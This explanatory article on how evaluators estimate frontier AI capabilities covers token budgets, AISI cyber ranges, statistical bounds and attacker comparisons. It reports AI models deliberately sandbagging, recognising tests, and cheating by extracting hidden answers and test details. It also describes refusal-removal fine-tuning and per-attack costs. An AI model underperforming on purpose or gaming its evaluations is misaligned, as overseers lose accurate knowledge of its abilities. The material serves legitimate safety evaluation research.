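The figures for ten short attempts count a task as solved if any of the ten was right, which amounts to assuming that someone can pick out the right one. Each short attempt also needs enough tokens to make useful progress. Dividing the budget helped on Humanity's Last Exam once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro it helped only above roughly 23 million.

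Newer models gained less from separate attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who wants the highest measured score should therefore try both rather than assume that what worked best for last year's model still does.

### Harder tasks, steadier results and fewer tokens

A newer model can have a higher success curve for several reasons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates three of them:

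- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it solves a task within its reach.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks.

Suppose an older model can solve 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts at those 40. A newer model might solve 60 tasks, succeed in 80% of its attempts at the original 40, or solve the original 40 as often with half the tokens. Only the first improvement would be evidence that new kinds of harm may have become possible.

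The researchers fitted a trend to the models' release dates. The table gives the estimated change on a task of average difficulty between the oldest and newest models tested, which were released about a year apart. The token figures are converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens written per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
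| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both improved most on the hardest tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently. AISI found that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

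### Network attacks at 100 million tokens

The Last Ones, a cyber range described by Folkerts and colleagues in a 2026 paper from AISI and Irregular, requires a long series of connected steps. A small token budget therefore limits performance more on this range than on a short puzzle. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three full attempts account for 96 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus's average.

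The Decoder describes a chart of the average number of steps against the tokens used. The curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after 1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 1 million, it would have missed most of the difference between the generations.

The 6 successes in 10 attempts reported in May came from a later version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version was also the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, one fewer than was reported in May, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

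AISI's publications differ somewhat on whether 100 million tokens is enough. In its April post, AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, and in its May post it expected further gains from larger budgets. But in the inference compute paper, the later version had nearly stopped improving before the limit, at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve also flattened, though much lower, probably because the model couldn't get past a difficult step. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has completed most of the test or that it is stuck.

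AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, a company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

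GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) and thinks improvements such as larger budgets could raise them. But a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. The results are a lower bound for attacks that start under those conditions, but may not be one for attacks from outside.

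### Why a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model's ability

AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve it. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. With a fixed token budget, models therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that only newer models can do.

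Suppose an older model scores 30% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 33% with 50 million, while a newer one scores 45% and 70%. Testing only at the smaller budget would understate what the older model can do at the larger one by 3 points, and what the newer model can do by 25. It would also show the newer model ahead by 15 points, when its lead at the larger budget is 37.

AISI found a similar effect in its time horizons for hacking tasks, which are like METR's but use a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Over the past year of releases, the growth trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every 4 months with the small budget would double every 2.5 months with the large one.

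The 14-hour figure is rough and probably depends on extrapolation, because in May the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said then that success rates without the small limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with the limit. The tasks are too easy to show whether a larger budget would help a model that strong.

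Newer models gained more from each increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. In METR's earlier test, four times as many tokens barely changed Claude Code's result, which also suggests that some software tasks benefit little from extra tokens.

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions, and it also tests with higher limits. This seems reasonable as long as nobody reads the trend as an estimate of what the newest model can do. Readers often can't make that distinction because many published sources leave out the test conditions. Of the 61 sources that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't say how many attempts the model made at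 each task.

### What rich and poor attackers can buy

A success curve shows what actors with different budgets could achieve, from a few dollars at the left-hand end to large sums at the right. A model that scores 5% at the left and 60% at the right is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who can pay for long attempts, while one that scores 55% at the left is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

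An attacker with little money will care most about the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at a task give these results:

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Successes in ten attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 | 1 | $20 |
| Medium | $6 | 5 | $12 |
| Large | $15 | 6 | $25 |

The cost per success is lowest at the medium limit, because the small limit stops most attempts too early and the large one allows a lot of spending on attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular also found in their own data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases. AISI suggests that evaluators choose the budget where this cost is lowest. That makes sense for estimating the cost of an attack, but it can miss the highest measured success rate, which in this example is 60% and requires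 the large limit.

Large token budgets are also less expensive than they sound. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

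On Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. One such run is within reach of an individual who has access to the model without its safeguards, while a thousand runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $168,000. At these prices, money limits how many attacks someone can attempt more than it limits how long each one can run. (Falling prices come later.)

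## Can the measured maximum be too low or too high?

Larger token budgets help only when a model was running out of tokens. The measured maximum can still be too low because the evaluators missed a better set-up or the model held back. It can be too high because of luck, leaked answers or cheating.

### The argument that no test can set an upper bound

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and a model that fails a task might succeed with more training or a new scaffold.

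Results on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, show that a measured maximum can be too low. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A published maximum of 5% would have been 66 percentage points too low, even for a single attempt.

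Models can also learn from what they read during a task. A model that narrowly fails each component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill while working, so testing the components separately may not show whether it can do the whole task.

This argument rules out a proof, but people deciding whether to release a model can work with a probable bound and a margin. Suppose a model scores 20%, the danger threshold is 50%, and in 19 of 20 earlier evaluations nobody improved on the evaluators' score by more than 25 points in the next six months. The evaluators could say that the attainable maximum will probably stay below 45% for six months, with a chance of being wrong between one in 20 and one in ten. This forecast assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and the same method would have failed badly for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflows.

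Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a developer could keep an upper bound on a model's capabilities up to date. The developer repeats the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, and responds if the model becomes dangerous. This works only while the weights are secure, because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have copied.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They agree that evaluators assessing misuse need to find only what human attackers could draw out of the model, and they think this is possible in principle but beyond current evaluations. Their argument is strongest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

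### No successes in 60 runs

Even for a single set-up, a long series of failures leaves some uncertainty. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 runs, the limit is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The last column of the table shows what an attacker with 20 independent tries could achieve if the true rate equaled the limit.

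| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even after sixty failures, a persistent attacker could still be more likely than not to succeed. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for its hacking tasks, 3,000 runs would cost $30,000.

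The runs may not be independent, either. If a team makes six attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model fails a given task for the same reason every time, the 60 runs provide little more information than ten would. The upper limit on the success rate is then closer to 26% than to 5%.

The limit also applies only to the set-up tested. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its office tasks without extra instructions, and no number of further runs without those instructions would have shown what it could do with them.

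### Models trained to hide a skill

More runs don't help if the model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Evaluators can't easily test how well they would detect this in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden skill and see which methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, but an evaluator would normally see only the score without it. The researchers then tried to raise the lower score to match the higher one without using the password.

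Fine-tuning on good demonstrations (correct answers written out in full) worked best. For programming and maths, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred, perhaps because each one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the hidden skill in others too, even when each had its own password.

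Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked model's performance. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model beat Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password. Anthropic had used a similar method to test Claude 3 for dangerous skills, training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

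They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming skill, where the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did worse at maths, where the locked model rarely found a right answer for the training to reinforce.

These were small models following a simple rule, and a model that hides a skill for its own reasons might be harder to unlock. In a separate toy experiment, models that had learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

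Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't made their models resistant to clever prompts, so they couldn't conclude much about prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested prompting on password-locked models and on models made more resistant by "circuit-breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal values while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who has tried only prompts therefore has weak grounds for saying a model can't write a certain kind of program.

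### Testers who didn't know which models were sandbagging

In these experiments, the researchers knew the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a harder exercise by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the models that did. The first team also gave some of the models harmless quirks to mislead the testers.

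| Model | What it was | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, before they could train it | After they could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

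The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal values. They classified only Oak correctly, and considered only Cedar fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple, but now got Oak wrong. They may have exaggerated their confidence, because winning required them to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each harmless model.

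The testers misjudged Cedar because it had learned to copy a real, weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, so its poor performance looked genuine in the transcripts. Yew's poor performance was genuine, but the testers found it suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

Prompting also misled the testers, because some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, improved harmless models as much as sandbagging ones.

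The most useful method in the first round was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, used here to distinguish honesty from deception. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but also for Baobab's double negatives, and the testers didn't trust it enough to rely on it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites newer work showing that probes vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another.

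Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same kind of task fully recovered the hidden skill of both sandbaggers. The researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game, because the testers had run out of time. The method was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, since Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks, although its password added only 13, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was hiding.

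An evaluator measuring a model's best performance can usually accept such gains whatever their cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy for sandbagging, but it can go wrong. In their noughts and crosses test, a single demonstration took most models close to 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning game.

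The exercise involved one team of testers and only ten models, including those in a trial round. It shows that a skilled team can fail, but not how often testers would fail in practice.

### Signs of sandbagging, and models that recognise tests

Outside testers often can't train a model, so researchers have looked in its answers for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Psychologists who suspect someone of faking an impairment may use a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows none of the answers will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 suggests that the person taking the test recognised the right answers and avoided them.

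Small models told to underperform seem to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, according to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), studies these patterns as a possible warning sign. It cautions that a sophisticated model could imitate both a normal score and a normal spread of answers.

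More capable models may be better at sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on MMLU. The models that were best at reasoning and following instructions were the most susceptible to sandbagging.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for whether a model is holding back that doesn't require knowing its true ability. The model answers data-analysis questions normally, and also with a note saying that it has answered ten correctly and will lose some of its capabilities if it gets any more right. A lower score with the note would suggest that it is holding back. The comparison would miss a model that held back both times. The model's instructions also tell it to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so the test can't show whether it would do so unprompted.

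A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", as well as cheating and concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that this behaviour was open enough for people to notice, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it.

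### When training removes underperformance

Training worked well on the password-locked models, but it might not work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Redwood Research argues that it often should, because a sandbagging model has to reason that it is being tested and should do badly. If that reasoning lowers the model's reward during training, the training can raise the reward by removing the reasoning. A few examples might be enough, just as a few can stop a model from refusing requests.

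This depends on three conditions, any of which can fail: the model must also hold back on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for holding back, and the penalty must change its behaviour.

A model might hold back only on tasks left out of training. Suppose evaluators train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five, and the model sandbags only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems. If that task is in the test half, the training never addresses the problem. Similarly, in the exercise with five models, training on other kinds of task helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests helped with neither, which suggests that even a helpful-only model could be sandbagging. A model might also notice that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and hold back again when it writes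 its own answers.

The training can penalise underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the model's best work, or if the graders can recognise that work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write examples of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. Copying people can also make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training on human demonstrations might remove a strategy that works well for them.

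Even a good training signal may not change the model enough. Evaluators may have too few demonstrations, or the model may sandbag so rarely that training has little effect on the sandbagging. In reinforcement learning, the model could avoid trying its best strategies, so training could not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests countering it by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with the training process itself, is more speculative and would probably require very advanced abilities.

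Sandbagging is also risky for the model. If it does badly on only a few tasks, its results may look odd beside its other scores, and if it does badly on many, ordinary training will probably remove the behaviour. This makes it hard to hide a familiar skill such as programming. It would be easier to hide an unfamiliar one, such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research thought models at the time couldn't sandbag in such a targeted way, but METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol make this less safe to assume now.

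### The best of ten equal set-ups

Choosing the best of many scores tends to make the measured maximum too high. Suppose a team tests ten set-ups on 50 tasks, and each set-up has a 50% chance of success on every task. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The best set-up will score about 61% on average, even though all ten are equally good.

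The table shows the expected best score for other numbers of set-ups and tasks when the true rate is always 50%.

| Set-ups tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% | 52% |
| 50 | 66% | 58% | 54% |

The effect is smaller if the set-ups tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The team can correct for this by running the winning set-up on fresh tasks, which is one reason to keep a separate test set. The set-up's earlier luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50% again. The new score can still be several points too high or too low by chance, but it no longer tends to be too high. This works only if the team tests just the winner, because the best of ten scores on the fresh tasks would again tend to be too high.

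An inflated score makes the measured maximum invalid as a lower bound on what the model can do, though it errs on the side of caution when used as an upper bound. It can also hide progress. If last year's model scored 61% by luck and this year's model scores 60% on fresh tasks, the new model seems no better, even though its true rate may be 10 points higher.

### Correcting for luck without new tasks

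A statistical correction can sometimes replace fresh tasks, which are expensive. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) developed two such corrections for the same problem in choosing between models. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, then estimated how well someone would do by using the best model for each question.

The simple method reports the highest ten-run average achieved by any model. With 21 models and only ten runs each, the top model has often just been lucky. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the simple method gives 53.6%, while the corrected figure is 49.1%. Across all the benchmarks, its estimates were too high by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%.

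One correction looks at how the estimate falls as the number of runs grows. If *O*(*G*) is the estimate from *G* runs per question, the basic curve is

*O*(*G*) = α + β*G*^(−λ)

and α is the estimate for an unlimited number of runs. In simulations, λ was between 0.25 and 0.75. The curve fitted well only from about 50 runs, so for ten runs Fowler and colleagues used a modified version.

Fowler and colleagues' other correction is a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates every success rate from all the data together, so one lucky series of runs has less effect. They tested their methods on simulated data where they knew the right answer, but they say that ten runs still leave some uncertainty. Evaluators could adapt either method to choose between set-ups.

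### Help that a real user wouldn't have

*The Capability Frontier* claims in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average reduction in errors, compared with the best single model, when all 21 models make ten attempts each and a free, perfect judge picks a correct answer whenever there is one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model scores 40.8%. Using the best model for each task would raise the score to 49.0%. Using ten attempts from every model and the perfect judge would raise it to 74.2%, at about 47 times the cost of the single model.

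The 74.2% is a fair estimate only for users who can check the answers themselves. The same limit applies to the gains from feedback on Humanity's Last Exam described earlier.

Leaked answers inflate a score in a similar way. Suppose a model finds the answers to 20 of 100 tasks online and solves 40% of the other 80. Its score is 52%, 12 points higher than it would probably get on new tasks of the same difficulty.

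### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models look for the answers to test tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On other tasks, its intermediate submissions included added code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

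METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work.

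METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

An evaluator could fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. In a hacking evaluation, the cheating may be worth recording as a skill, because a model that breaks into the grading software has shown that it can find and exploit a flaw, even if it hasn't completed the task.

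### When a model solves nearly everything

Evaluators can set a useful upper bound on a model's capability only if the model fails some of their tasks. If it solves all 100 tasks in a suite, the suite is saturated. The measured maximum is then 100%, which no actor could exceed, and evaluators can't tell from this score how difficult tasks must be before the model starts to fail.

A time horizon has the same problem. METR estimates it from how success falls as tasks get longer, so the test must include long tasks that the model often fails. Without them, very different horizons can fit the results about equally well. METR says 270 hours is well beyond the range where its tasks give reliable measurements.

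Scores become hard to interpret even before they reach 100%. If a model solves 97 of 100 tasks, the other three may be faulty rather than difficult, and if another model solves 99, the difference could easily be chance. In Fowler and colleagues' experiment, the 21 models with a perfect judge reached 100%, after rounding, on five of the 16 benchmarks, so those five couldn't have measured any further improvement.

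A saturated suite can still show that a model has passed a low danger threshold, but it can't show that the model is below a higher one. Showing that requires harder tasks, which are slow to make. Timing one skilled person on a 270-hour task takes nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and timing two people on each of 20 such tasks takes 10,800 hours. By the time the new suite is ready, the next model may solve most of it.

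## What does the result say about highly skilled actors, and about less skilled ones?

The worked example gave each actor an invented attainable maximum, which showed whether 60% was an upper bound for that actor. Evaluators of a real model don't know these maximums, so they have to compare themselves with each kind of actor.

### Testers as stand-ins for an attacker

Redwood Research uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work in which a red team stands in for the people who might misuse a model. If the red team is at least as good at elicitation as the real attackers, its best score is an upper bound on theirs.

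Redwood Research separates this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which estimates how dangerous a model might be if it behaves differently in real use than in tests, for instance because it was sandbagging the tests. A team more skilled than any human attacker could still get that estimate wrong.

According to Redwood Research, human-bounding elicitation is essentially a comparison of labour and skills. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model and is probably more skilled. For organised attackers, evaluators should also compare tools and money. Money can make up for a shortage of labour or computation, but it may not buy a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about.

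Criminals can put in far more labour than testers. Five testers working for three weeks put in 600 hours, while four criminals working full-time for a year put in about 8,000. The testers may achieve more per hour because they have a helpful-only model and the developer's support, but they would have to achieve about 13 times as much per hour to make up the difference.

### From a lone amateur to a state programme

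The table applies the comparison to four kinds of actor. It assumes a professional red team with a few weeks and a helpful-only model.

| Actor | Where the testers are probably ahead | Where they may be behind | Is the measured maximum an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Skill, labour, tools and money | Very little | Yes, on the same tasks and with the tools of the time |
| Criminal group | Access to the model without safeguards, experience with elicitation | Time, money, private attack tools | Only if the group has no better tools and not much more time |
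| State programme | Perhaps earlier access to the model | All four, and secret knowledge | Usually not |
| Whole open-source community | Access before release | Labour and variety of ideas | Not for the community, but often for a single member |

For amateurs, the result limits how high one person's chance of success could be, not the chance that at least one of many succeeds. If 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-1,000 chance, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A test with 60 runs and no successes couldn't rule out a one-in-1,000 chance per person.

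A criminal group may already have stolen passwords, its own hacking software and people who know a particular kind of target well. If it connects the model to that software, it has a set-up the evaluators never tried. The evaluators can reduce this gap by hiring professional hackers and giving the model good commercial tools, but they can't easily tell how much better the criminals' private tools are.

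Secret knowledge has the same effect as a better prompt. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 hacking tasks, 15 of them only because it doesn't know about a flaw that a state agency has found and kept secret. If the agency describes the flaw to the model in one sentence, the score rises from 60% to 75%. Evaluators can't do this because they don't know about the flaw, but they can plant flaws of their own, tell the model about them and report the higher score separately. This gives a rough estimate of how much such knowledge raises the score.

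A state may also need the model least, because its staff may already be able to complete most of the tasks without help.

Redwood Research accepts that no red team can match the whole open-source community, and says a developer probably couldn't build a stand-in for all machine learning researchers. But when the community publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it too. The team stays competitive with a lone attacker who relies on published methods, as long as it repeats its tests when those methods improve. This doesn't hold for an attacker who keeps an improvement private.

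### An expert working with the model

The tests described so far mostly measure a model working alone, but a skilled attacker would probably work with it, choosing the approach, correcting mistakes and doing the steps that the model can't do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend measuring three things on the same tasks: people alone with ordinary tools (*H*), the model alone (*AI*), and people working with the model (*HAI*). They define two ratios:

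uplift: *U* = *HAI* / *H*

synergy: *S* = *HAI* / the larger of *H* and *AI*

An uplift above 1 means that people do better with the model than without it. A synergy above 1 means that the pair does better than either could alone. These invented results show why the two can point in different directions:

| | Expert alone | Model alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good partnership | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2.0 | 1.33 |
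| Poor partnership | 40% | 60% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

In the good partnership, a test without people would give 60% and understate the danger by 20 points. In the poor one, the expert does better with the model than without it, but would have done better still by letting the model work by itself.

Small corrections matter most on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It then completes the whole task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an expert corrects half of the model's errors, the success rate rises to 95% per step and 60% for the whole task. But if the expert also spoils one in ten of the model's correct steps, the success rate falls to 86% per step and 22% for the whole task.

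Experts working with a model don't always do better than the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. It also cites a study in which doctors diagnosed patients only slightly better with a language model than without one, and the model again did better alone. These studies show that evaluators can't assume an expert will work well with a model. They don't rule out a dangerous partnership, though, because an attacker may learn to use the model more effectively than a doctor does in a short experiment.

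Attackers may also work in teams. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should study uplift to groups and institutions as well as to individuals. A biologist and a programmer, for example, could each do work that neither the other nor the model can do. The paper also predicts many failures where people, AI and equipment have to work together, which a test of the model alone would miss.

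### OpenAI's imitation of a well-funded attacker

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that a resourceful attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could collect specialised data and train the model further, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's team took the attacker's role and tried to remove the refusals of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

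The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing. Even so, it beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level, by only one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It also remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

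The hacking scores hardly changed. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on simulated networks without hints, and the other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but defenders would probably notice them on a live system.

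OpenAI's testers had better training methods than almost any attacker would, so their result is a useful upper bound for an amateur and perhaps for many criminal groups. But their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were basic. A state with its own collection of such flaws might have done better, so the result isn't an upper bound for a state programme.

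The conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing risks is easier to defend. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models comparable extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and ran most of the tests itself, and the finding contributed to its decision to release the models.

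### What $36 of computation added

An attacker with far less money can also exceed the performance measured in a one-off test. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical attacker with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had to improve a hacking agent without outside knowledge or help from a stronger model.

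The agent used a freely available model with 32 billion parameters. On 36 tasks from a competition for high school students, its average success rate in a single attempt was 58%. The best use of the budget raised performance to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

Part of the gain comes from allowing the attacker repeated attempts. That is realistic for someone studying a program on their own computer, but not for someone attacking a login page that locks the account after a few failures. An attacker with one chance and a small budget would have to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found much more expensive. They recommend assessing the risk separately for the two situations.

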